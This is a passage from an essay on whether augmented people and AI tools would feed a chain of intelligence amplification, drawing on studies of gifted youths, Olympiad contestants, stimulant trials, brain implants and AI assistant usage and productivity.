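No strongly augmented people exist yet, so the closest evidence comes from people who are naturally able. Two studies of such people are less biased evidence than the Manhattan Project because they include those who went on to do nothing remarkable. One followed American children who did unusually well on a mathematics test at 13, and the other traced teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

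### Children who took a college entrance exam

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He gave bright 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam that American students normally take at about 17. Few of them had studied much of the mathematics in it, so they had to work out many of the answers by reasoning. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, surveyed people whose scores in the 1970s had put them in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. The 1,650 who replied, 1,037 men and 613 women, were mostly in their late forties or early fifties. More than a quarter of the original group did not reply, and if those people had accomplished less, the results somewhat overstate the group's success.

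About a third of the 1,650 had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, compared with just under 2% of Americans. Of the whole group, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The rest worked in many fields, including medicine, finance, computing, school teaching and general business, and some were homemakers. Together, the 1,650 had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and 8% of them held a patent, compared with about 1% of the population.

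Three-quarters of the group, all of whom had shown high mathematical ability at 13, had never published a refereed article in any subject. The rest averaged about 19 articles each. High mathematical ability at 13 made a research career far more likely, but most of the group did something else.

They also cared more about their families than about their work. When the survey asked what made life worth living, at least 60% of both men and women mentioned family, and no more than 20% mentioned work. People who argue about what more intelligent people will build rarely take this into account.

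Over the previous fifteen years, the men had spent an average of 51 hours a week on their careers and the women 40. Asked about their ideal job, 30% of the women and 7% of the men said they would work fewer than 40 hours a week. The men gave more weight to high pay, full-time work and having an impact, and the women to part-time work, close relationships and community. Both groups gave similar importance to developing their intellectual interests and improving the human condition, and they were equally satisfied with their lives.

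The median income was about $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women. Among full-time workers the gap narrowed to roughly $145,000 and $100,000, and household incomes were nearly the same, because the women's husbands earned far more than the men's wives. The women started work when many careers were only just opening to them. A survey taken in middle age cannot easily separate what they had always wanted from what employers, husbands and children made practical.

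For a recursive chain, the choice of field matters more than working hours. The men's 51 hours are about 1.3 times the women's 40, but the share of able people who choose a relevant field could easily vary tenfold or more.

### Ability compared with interest

In 2017 and 2018, the study's staff surveyed two more groups of people, aged about 50. The first was 334 people whose SAT scores at age 12 had placed them in the top 1 in 10,000. The second was 525 people recruited in 1992 from doctoral programmes at leading American departments of science, engineering and mathematics. The table combines men and women.

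| By about age 50 | Top 1% at 13 | Top 1 in 10,000 at 12 | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published any refereed article | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Published in science or engineering outside the life sciences | 10% | 24% | 74% |
| Held a patent | 8% | 16% | 35% |
| Had tenure at a research university | 4% | 11% | 14% |

People with more extreme ability did more research on every measure. But the doctoral students were three times as likely as the top 1 in 10,000 to publish in the physical sciences and engineering, even though their ability was closer to the top 1 in 200. Their departments had admitted people who already liked science and had stuck with it, and this group produced far more scientists than the one chosen only for its scores. That holds even though some of the difference in publishing is automatic, since it is hard to finish a doctorate in these subjects without publishing,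 and the two groups were much closer in how many won tenure.

Many able people who do not become scientists go into other demanding professions. *Systematic Literature Review*, a survey of research on gifted adults at work, describes an earlier study that compared graduate students with people identified by childhood tests. The graduate students were more likely to be university lecturers, scientists or engineers, but the difference fell by more than half when doctors and lawyers were also counted. The review also finds that gifted people are more likely than people known for high achievement to work for themselves. If augmented people are similar, many would choose their own projects.

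### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which teams of up to six school pupils from each country try to solve six hard problems individually. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, searched databases of mathematics doctorates and publications for all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They also searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 who had won medals.

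About 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and a third of those doctorates came from the world's ten leading departments. One in a hundred contestants later gave an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and about one in five hundred won a Fields Medal. The teenagers who scored higher were more likely to continue in mathematics, with each extra point raising the chance of a doctorate by about one percentage point.

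Among medallists from rich countries, 26% worked in university mathematics, 11% in other university departments and 19% in industry. Agarwal and Gaule found no online profile for the remaining 44% or so. At least 37% were academics, well above the rate among the American 13-year-olds. The share doing research is probably higher, because some of those in industry must do research too. The Olympiad selects for enthusiasm as well as ability, since contestants usually spend months or years practising problems their schools do not require.

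The income of a contestant's home country made a large difference. Among contestants with the same score at 18, those from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than those from rich countries, where the rate was 26%. They also produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56% because they read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.

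The missing mathematicians did not clearly turn up in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. They may have had worse universities or needed to earn money sooner. Some may have entered the contest mainly to win a university place and had little interest in mathematics. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first two would also apply to augmented people. An augmented teenager in a poor country might end up running the family business, while one in Boston with the same gain would join a laboratory.

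### Baumol on where talent goes

The economist William Baumol (1990) proposed a general explanation of such choices in *Entrepreneurship*. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. Some do this productively, for example by introducing a cheaper way to make steel. Others do it unproductively, perhaps by finding a legal trick that diverts a competitor's income to themselves, or destructively, by plundering. Baumol thought that the supply of entrepreneurs varied between societies, but that their contribution varied much more, because it depended on the "rules of the game", his term for the rewards a society gives to different activities.

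In ancient Rome, a man of good family could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia honestly and still came home with 2.2 million sesterces, when 600,000 a year paid for a life of luxury. Freed slaves largely ran trade and industry. They carried a stigma for life and tended to retire to a country estate if they made enough money. Baumol repeats a Roman story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward. Tiberius checked that nobody else knew the secret, then had him beheaded. The story may well be false, but the historian Moses Finley, whom Baumol quotes, noticed that none of the Roman authors who told it asked why the inventor had gone to an emperor instead of an investor.

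Imperial China gave its highest rewards to men who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Song dynasty the government held these examinations every three years, and only a few hundred candidates nationwide passed each time. Successful candidates could become officials, and many then took more from the people they governed than their studies had cost. Merchants could grow rich, but their social standing remained low and the state could confiscate their property. Many spent their money preparing their descendants for the examinations.

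In early medieval Europe, the way to get rich was to take somebody else's land and castle. William Marshal, the fourth son of a minor noble, fought his way up to become one of the richest men in England. Barons and their builders developed round stone towers that attackers could not bring down by digging under the corners. By the end of the eleventh century the rewards had changed. Towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes, and the Cistercian monks, who were exempt from many tolls and tithes, were soon building and improving water mills on a large scale. The monks also sued to stop their neighbours from using animal-driven mills, so the same people did both productive and unproductive work. In the fourteenth century, long wars again made fighting more profitable, and companies of mercenaries roamed France and Italy.

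Baumol relied on historians' work and said that his cases could not prove the theory. He also chose the cases himself, and one can usually find some reward that changed at about the same time as people's behaviour. The Chinese case fits the theory least well, because the examinations flourished in Song China, one of the most inventive societies of its age, which had movable type, the magnetic compass at sea and a huge iron industry. Invention may have continued because nearly all the candidates failed and had to find something else to do.

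The Olympiad results support the idea that surroundings direct talent, though they do not show that rewards are the reason. Baumol's categories are also limited for following a chain of amplification, because productive work includes nearly everything useful. A society that rewards invention well might get better bicycles and hospitals without getting a better brain implant. The history of chips shows that building missiles can do more for the next stage of amplification than much peaceful work does.

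### Engineers and lawyers

*The Allocation of Talent*, a 1991 theory paper by the economists Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, argues that very able people go where they can apply their advantage on the largest scale. A slightly better surgeon can still operate on only a few patients a day, but someone who writes slightly better software may sell it to millions. When the most able people start companies, they innovate and the economy grows, but when they instead capture wealth that others have produced (rent seeking), they slow growth.

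To test this, Murphy and colleagues compared economic growth across countries with what their college students were studying. They estimated that having ten percentage points more students in engineering was associated with growth about 0.5 points a year faster, while having ten points more in law was associated with growth about 0.3 points a year slower.

These are correlations, though they would be enormous effects if the students' choices caused them. Growth could easily cause enrolment instead, because a country that is building factories needs engineers and pays them well. A third factor could also explain both. Where a government job is the safest route to a good income, law faculties may fill up, and the economy may grow slowly because officials obstruct business. Degrees are also an imperfect guide to careers, since many people with law degrees never practise. The comparison is consistent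 with the theory, but it is weak evidence that moving students from law to engineering would make a country richer.

### Does finance take scientists away?

Finance is the most often cited modern example of talent going to the wrong place. The economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef estimated that American workers in finance earned about the same as equally educated workers in other industries until 1990, but about 50% more by 2006. For top executives, the premium reached 250%. They attributed around half of the increase in the average premium to the greater risk that earnings in finance would fall.

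Banks and investment funds have used some of this money to hire mathematicians and physicists. James Simons, a prominent geometer, left his university post in 1978 to trade currencies and later founded Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that preferred to hire scientists with no experience of Wall Street. He worked mostly in finance after 1978, but he gave billions of dollars to mathematics, biology and other sciences, which paid for many other people's research, much as gamers' money paid for faster chips.

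There is less evidence that finance takes the people who would contribute most to science. Among MIT students who majored in science or engineering between 1994 and 2012, good grades were the best predictor of later patents, and students with better grades were less likely to take a first job in finance. Finance in Sweden also seems to have kept attracting much the same sort of people, despite its large pay premium. The military and school test results of people entering the industry did not improve as its pay rose, even among the highest earners.

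The prospect of finance jobs may still have influenced what students studied. The crisis of 2008 and 2009 removed many of those jobs, and some MIT students seem to have responded by majoring in science or engineering instead of economics or management. So finance may draw people away from science before they graduate, and they may more often be students who could have become decent engineers than the very best researchers.

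AI companies have had a much stronger effect on their own field. According to Stanford University's AI Index, roughly 41% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2011, and about the same share went to universities. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% to universities. As companies competed for the best-known researchers, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few people in leadership roles could expect anything that large.

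A likely reason for the difference is that a physicist who joins a bank has to give up physics, whereas an AI researcher who joins a company can continue the same research with more pay and far better computers. If so, a company with a profitable product could probably attract plenty of augmented people who were already interested in working on the next stage of amplification, but it might have to pay a great deal to get the rest.

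### How many would do next-stage work?

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many augmented people would do next-stage work if they behaved like the 1,650 in the American study. No survey has measured this, so the estimate rests on several assumptions. The table gives a narrow estimate and a broad one.

| Step | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Those with tenure at a major research university | Those with a scientific publication or a patent, plus others in computing |
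| Their share of the whole group | 4.1% | 28%, plus an assumed 10% |
| Assumed fraction whose work helps the next stage | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 |
| Share doing next-stage work | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The narrow estimate counts only tenured academics and assumes that one in forty of them works on something like brain implants, the genetics of intelligence or software that helps people think. It leaves out researchers in companies and is probably too low.

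The broad version is probably an overestimate. It adds the 10% who had published in the life sciences, the 10% who had published in other sciences or engineering, and the 8% with patents, as though nobody belonged to more than one of these groups. The extra 10% is a guess at the share of programmers and engineers who had neither published nor patented anything. The fraction of one in four assumes that much work in computing, neuroscience and genetics brings the next stage nearer, even if nobody doing it intends that.

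Both versions assume that augmented people would choose their careers much as Americans born around 1960 did. The low figure also fits the computer engineer Wei Dai's observation that very few highly intelligent people work on the risks of AI, though his observation concerns a different cause.

The share of people is larger than the share of effort, because someone who spends three years on a relevant project and then becomes a manager counts fully toward the share of people but only slightly toward the share of effort. Suppose people in the narrow group work on the next stage full time and people in the broad group spend a fifth of their careers on it. The reinvestment share is then between 0.1% and about 2%. In the earlier example of 10,000 augmented people and a next stage that needs 2,000 ordinary person-years, the wait would be 133 years at the lower share and 7 years at the higher one.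 Much of that gap comes from the assumed fractions of one in forty and one in four, which nobody has measured.

### Why augmented people might choose differently

There might be far more augmented people than there were people in these studies. If there were a million, even at the low estimate a thousand would do next-stage work, and they would finish the same 2,000 person-years in about sixteen months. But the share doing this work might fall as the number of augmented people grew. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that talented mathematicians who left the collapsing Soviet Union for the United States displaced some American mathematicians, because university posts were limited. Similarly, if a million augmented people competed for the present number of laboratory jobs, most would have to work elsewhere unless somebody paid for more laboratories.

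Augmented people might be more able than anyone in the studies. Some of the methods that tsvibt considers are meant to produce people far beyond the top 1 in 10,000, and there is no group of such people to study. The share who did research rose between the top 1% and the top 1 in 10,000, and it may keep rising above that level, but banks, governments and law firms would presumably raise their offers to augmented people too.

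Augmented people's upbringing could matter a great deal to their careers, because a child who knows her parents paid for her intelligence may grow up with firm ideas about what it is for. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár decided before his daughters were born to raise them as prodigies. All three became outstanding chess players, and Judit, the youngest, was the strongest woman player in history. William James Sidis, whose parents also set out to raise a genius, entered Harvard at 11 in 1909. As an adult he avoided academic life, took a series of clerical jobs and wrote a book about collecting streetcar transfers. The same ambition in parents can therefore lead to very different careers, but we can't infer how often high expectations succeed from two families who are famous because they were unusual.

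Many parents who choose their children's traits would probably be delighted to raise a surgeon or a judge, and few are likely to have in mind a career developing the next method of amplification. The Chinese merchants who prepared their descendants for the imperial examinations had the money to support almost any ambition, but they chose the career their society already admired most.

The first adults to choose a drug or an implant for themselves may be people who are fascinated by the technology, in which case they would resemble the doctoral students more than the children who happened to score well on a test. If a company gave its first implants to neuroscientists who wanted to design the next version, its reinvestment share could be far above 10% for several years, though it would probably fall once the company began selling implants to everyone else.

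## Stimulant drugs and brain implants

The able people in those studies were born that way, whereas stimulant drugs and brain implants are attempts to change an existing brain. So far, people have used the drugs mostly to stay awake or beat a rival, and the implants are still being tested, mostly in people with paralysis.

### Pills for soldiers and pilots

Between April and July 1940, while Germany was invading France, the German army and air force received more than 35 million methamphetamine tablets, most of them sold as Pervitin. Britain supplied its own forces with about 72 million amphetamine tablets during the war. Commanders wanted men who could march or fly through the night. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argues that Allied tests never showed amphetamine to be clearly better than caffeine for tired men, and that the Allies adopted it largely because it made the men more confident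 and aggressive.

The practice continued long after the war. In a survey of 464 American fighter pilots who served in the 1991 Gulf War, 57% said they had taken dextroamphetamine during the fighting, and 61% of those users called it essential to their missions. The US Air Force later also approved modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, for some bomber crews. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes a test in which ten pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and felt more vigorous, alert and confident on modafinil. But those are the pilots' own ratings, and a tired pilot who feels confident may still be flying badly. According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, repeated doses of modafinil did not stop people's thinking from deteriorating over a long period without sleep.

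The air forces paid for these drugs and used the extra waking hours for missions. Modafinil came from a French company whose chemists were looking for painkillers when they noticed, apparently without the help of amphetamine, that one of their compounds made mice unusually active.

### Students, surgeons and a mathematician

A 2001 survey of nearly 11,000 students at 119 American colleges found that 6.9% had ever taken a prescription stimulant without a prescription, and 4.1% had done so in the past year. Use was more common at colleges that were harder to get into. At one large Midwestern university, 65% of the students who took stimulants this way said they did it to concentrate, 60% to help them study and 31% to get high.

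Figures for professionals are less reliable. In 2008 the journal *Nature* polled 1,400 readers. One in five had taken drugs to improve concentration or memory without a medical reason, but users may have been keener to answer. Of more than 1,100 surgeons questioned at conferences in Germany, about 9% admitted in an ordinary anonymous questionnaire to using prescription or illegal drugs for this purpose. The estimate rose to 20% with a technique that hides each person's answer even from the researchers, so surveys that ask directly may miss half the users.

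Some users use the gain for research. The mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines for the last decades of his life and published about 1,500 papers. In 1979 his friend Ronald Graham bet him $500 that he could not stop for a month. Erdős won, then complained that he had got nothing done and that the bet had set mathematics back a month. Withdrawal may explain that month as much as the loss of any enhancement does, and he had been extraordinarily productive before he started taking the drugs. He used his working time to prove theorems and showed no interest in better drugs.

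### What the trials measured

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Ilieva, Hook and Farah combined 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) in healthy people. They measured gains in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.2 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

| Ability tested | Average gain (standard deviations) | New percentile for an average person |
|---|---|---|
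| Resisting an automatic response | 0.20 | 58th |
| Working memory | 0.13 | 55th |
| Remembering soon after learning | 0.20 | 58th |
| Remembering after a longer delay | 0.45 | 67th |

The largest gain is also one of the least certain. Ilieva and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results on working memory and delayed recall had gone unpublished, and judged the overall effect probably modest. On an IQ scale, 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points, a tenth of the minimum that tsvibt would call strong amplification. Even this comparison overstates the benefit, because a better score on one memory test is not a gain in general intelligence.

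Easy tests may hide the drugs' benefit. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no effect on thinking at any of several doses, but many of its volunteers already had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests. Chess leaves much more room for improvement. In a 2017 trial, Franke and colleagues had 39 male players take methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo on different days and play 15-minute games against a computer adjusted to their strength. The drugs made the players think longer, so they lost more games on time, and across all 3,059 games none of the drugs improved their results. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time and adjusted for the length of the rest, scores were roughly 13 to 15% higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. A researcher who has months to solve a problem might benefit more than a chess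 player with limited time.

A less encouraging experiment, *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), gave 40 healthy adults problems in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. People solved only about half of the problems, though the four-minute time limit almost never mattered. At each session, held at least a week apart, they took a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

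The drugs did not significantly change the chance of finding the best solution, but people taking them packed slightly less value on average. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out about six more times. Their initial choice of items was more random, and each move gained them less value. Boyden hoped for a way to amplify motivation, and these drugs did make people try harder, but their effort was less systematic.

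People who gained the most per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers rose above it. If this is right, stimulants would be an especially poor choice for the best researchers, who matter most to a chain. *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes a similar pattern in working memory, where people who did worst without methylphenidate gained the most from it. But the reversal needs to be replicated in a larger group. Dextroamphetamine and methylphenidate work in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other, which is hard to explain and may be partly noise.

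Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a stimulant works. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* describes an earlier study by Ilieva, Boland and Farah in which amphetamine had no significant effect on memory, creativity or intelligence, though participants believed it had helped.

### A gain too small to compound

Suppose a stimulant made every researcher 5% more productive, which is optimistic given these results, and they all worked on finding a better one. A ten-year search would then take about nine and a half years. If the following drug needed even 6% more work to find, that search would take longer than the first. The reinvestment share cannot exceed 100%, so assigning more researchers to the search could not make up for such a small gain.

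The gains from successive drugs also do not add up. A better stimulant would mostly replace the old one, because amphetamine and methylphenidate act on the same chemical signals in the brain and taking both is dangerous. Increasing the dose soon does more harm than good.

A 5% gain among a million researchers could still be as useful as 50,000 more researchers, who could cure diseases or design better computers. But the gain would happen only once, and a chain of gains, each leading to the next, would require a drug with a far larger effect. People who take today's drugs are no better able to find one than anyone else.

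### Examination ranks and finished operations

Some of the benefits people seek from these drugs are relative gains, which help a person only by moving them ahead of somebody else. These gains would not help the next stage even if the drugs had a large effect. Suppose 1,000 students compete for 100 places at a medical school. A student who takes a stimulant and rises from 105th to 95th takes a place from another student, and the school still trains 100 doctors. If all 1,000 take the drug and improve equally, the ranking stays the same, although everyone has paid for the pills.

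An absolute gain adds to what people produce in total. A surgeon who stays alert at the end of a long shift and avoids a mistake helps a patient without taking anything from another surgeon. Many gains are partly absolute and partly relative. If the students learn more anatomy while competing for places, their future patients may benefit too. Gains in chess are almost purely relative, since one player's extra half point comes from an opponent. Staying awake longer helps an air force mostly by giving it an advantage over an enemy that has to sleep.

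Only absolute gains make people more productive at building the next stage. But relative gains can create much stronger demand, because each buyer's advantage disappears when rivals buy the same thing, and then they all want something better. Competing buyers could fund a long series of improvements, as rival states did with chips, but only if there is a promising line of research to fund. Stimulants have had eager buyers for nearly ninety years without this happening, probably because chemists never found a much better drug.

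### Implants at the end of 2026

Brain implants may have more room to improve. Neuralink's implant reads signals from the brain so that a person who cannot use their hands can control a computer. It does not cure paralysis or restore movement. In late November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. The FDA has not approved the implant itself. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the trial. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company has had more than 30 participants so far.

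Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements, gives the best idea of how well people can control a computer with a brain implant. Several participants have reached about 8 to 10 bits per second, the usual range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. These are very good results for someone who is paralysed, but a healthy person can do roughly as well with a mouse and keyboard, without surgery.

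Other companies also aim to replace lost abilities:

- Neuracle, a Chinese company, won approval in March 2026 to sell an implant called NEO. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* describes how it lets people with spinal injuries grasp objects by controlling an air-powered glove. A patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026).
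- Paradromics, based in Texas, implanted its first long-term device in June. Paradromics (2026) says the recipient now talks through synthesised speech, sends text messages and makes phone calls.
- Synchron threads its device through a vein, which avoids open brain surgery. Ten people used the first version to send e-mails, browse and shop online. The company has paused trials of the second because of a faulty cable, as Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports from an investigation by *WIRED*.

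The longest record comes from BrainGate, a network of academic trials that began in 2004. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) summarises a study of 14 BrainGate participants, whose implants recorded for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes picked up individual neurons, and that share fell by only seven percentage points over time. But only three of the 14 implants tested for cursor control were more than 70% as accurate as an able-bodied person with a mouse.

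The BrainGate researchers also found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 1,000 electrodes to 10,000 would help only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enhance people by adding electrodes. But the tests only involved moving a cursor, and a million connections might allow something quite different.

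Safety is another reason healthy people are unlikely to volunteer soon, though a person who cannot speak may reasonably accept the risks. An earlier BrainGate report counted 68 device-related problems, mostly irritated skin, and six serious ones linked to the device or surgery. None caused permanent major disability. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the whole field, found that the groups studied were small and hard to compare, and warned against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

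### Founders, investors and patients

The founders have much larger ambitions. Elon Musk has suggested that Neuralink's implants could let people learn languages, share thoughts and keep up with AI, though Fortune (2023) notes that he has always said the company would start with brain injuries. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that merging with machines was probably humanity's best outcome. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI invested about $250 million in it.

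Private share sales in the summer of 2026 valued Neuralink at up to $42 billion, or more than a billion dollars per trial participant, so investors seem to be paying for more than the present trials. They may expect millions of healthy customers, a large medical market or simply another success for Musk, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

Defence money has also supported both treatment and enhancement. In 2017 DARPA, ARPA's successor, announced $65 million for Paradromics and other recipients to develop implants that might eventually communicate with a million neurons. The stated uses included restoring sight and speech. Two years later DARPA funded research on devices that need no surgery, intended for healthy soldiers who might use them to control drones. DARPA has therefore been the funder most open about wanting enhancement, but its interest is in soldiers, and it has no particular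 reason to enhance neuroscientists.

The patients use their implants to get back to ordinary life. Tesla Mag mentions a woman who makes digital art, a man who fed himself with a robotic arm and a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, has gone back to university to study neuroscience. If he goes on to work on implants, he will be a rare user who helps to build the next generation of them.

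Patients already contribute in another way, by testing the devices. Several of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out within weeks of surgery, and Neuralink restored his control of the cursor by changing its software. After further changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The hours patients spend testing are next-stage work, because the developers could not improve the devices without them. But the implant only lets patients take part and does not make them better at designing implants.

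The designers remain unaugmented because the trials admit only people with serious disabilities. The neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had spent decades developing electrodes, got around this restriction in 2014 by paying a surgeon in Belize to implant some in his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, then spent several weeks recording his neurons while he talked, to help develop a speech device for paralysed people. He clearly wanted to build the next stage, but his implant could only record, so it gave him more data without improving his ability to do the research.

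## AI assistants and the people who use them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, drafts text and writes software on request. It is the kind of tool Engelbart had in mind. The people who build AI assistants can use them at their desks, whereas Kennedy had to fly to Belize to try an implant on himself. By July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week. Researchers can therefore see what a large part of the public does with a new capability, instead of inferring it from the careers of gifted children.

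### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They took one message from each and had language models sort the messages by topic and purpose, so no person read them. The sample excludes business and education plans, users under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used to train OpenAI's models. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI.

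In June 2024, 53% of messages were unrelated to paid work, and a year later 73% were. Work messages more than tripled in that time, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, so people seem to find more personal uses for the tool as they get used to it.

Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance (such as workout plans or homework help), looking up information, and writing. About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. Most of these messages look more useful than the distractions that worried Boyden, though people have many other sources of amusement.

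Programming, the topic closest to building a better assistant, made up 4.2% of messages, and most programming has nothing to do with AI. But at the volume of June 2025, 4.2% is about 110 million messages a day.

People use Claude more for paid work than for personal tasks. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, a version of Claude for longer tasks. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), and personal ones most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%).

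At weekends, people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked less about data storage and the inner workings of websites, and more about computer games, automated trading and the design of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). Some people evidently do next-stage work, such as designing agents, as a hobby.

Neither study has a category for research. Anthropic sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework, so a neuroscientist's data analysis would count as work, as would advertising copy. Conversations that produce academic papers and theses are mostly classified as coursework. Counting messages also gives a recipe the same weight as a step in a proof. The ChatGPT figures leave out company accounts and so understate paid work. The biggest gap is that neither study can follow people after the conversation ends, so we can't tell whether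 someone who saves an hour on a report writes a second one or goes home early.

### What happens to the saved effort

Software companies keep detailed records of who wrote what, so they are a good place to look for the missing hour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally check before merging. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

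By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. Causes other than AI may explain some of that increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% at first and grew with months of use. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14 to 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

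The developers worked more rather than taking the gain as leisure. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Their employer was counting pull requests, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done if left to choose. They added features and fixed bugs, and since the company sells a customer-support platform, most of the gain presumably went into better customer support. A little went into tools for the developers themselves, because the company had begun using its own AI agents by the end of the study.

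Much of the added work fell to the people who review code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. It is reassuring that developers did not have to undo changes more often, but counting undone changes misses slow damage, such as code that nobody understands. The study also does not establish how much the extra code was worth.

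*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

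| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to 30% more finished software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either many of the added apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

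Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each step, such as checking changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified example shows how severe this is. Suppose a single step depends equally on code and human judgement, with that elasticity:

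output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × judgement⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and judgment both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises output by only 26%, because the same person still has to judge the code.

The choice of measure greatly changes the estimated pace of a recursive chain. In the earlier example of 10,000 augmented people with a reinvestment share of 1%, the first wait is about seven years if they are 2.8 times as productive, the estimate from commits, and over fifteen years if they are 1.3 times as productive, the estimate from releases.

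Employers also decide how to use the productivity gain. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to either make teams smaller and then retrain people for the slow later steps, or keep everyone and run more projects. A company that cuts staff uses the gain to lower its costs, and its former employees may spend their time quite differently.

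### Inside the AI laboratories

An engineer at an AI laboratory can use today's AI assistants to improve the next assistant or the software that trains it. The people who build these tools are also the first to benefit from them, as Engelbart intended, and their employers pay them to work full time on the next improvements.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and finds traces of AI use in 17% of merged pull requests by the end of the period studied. This figure is a minimum, because developers can use an assistant without leaving a trace.

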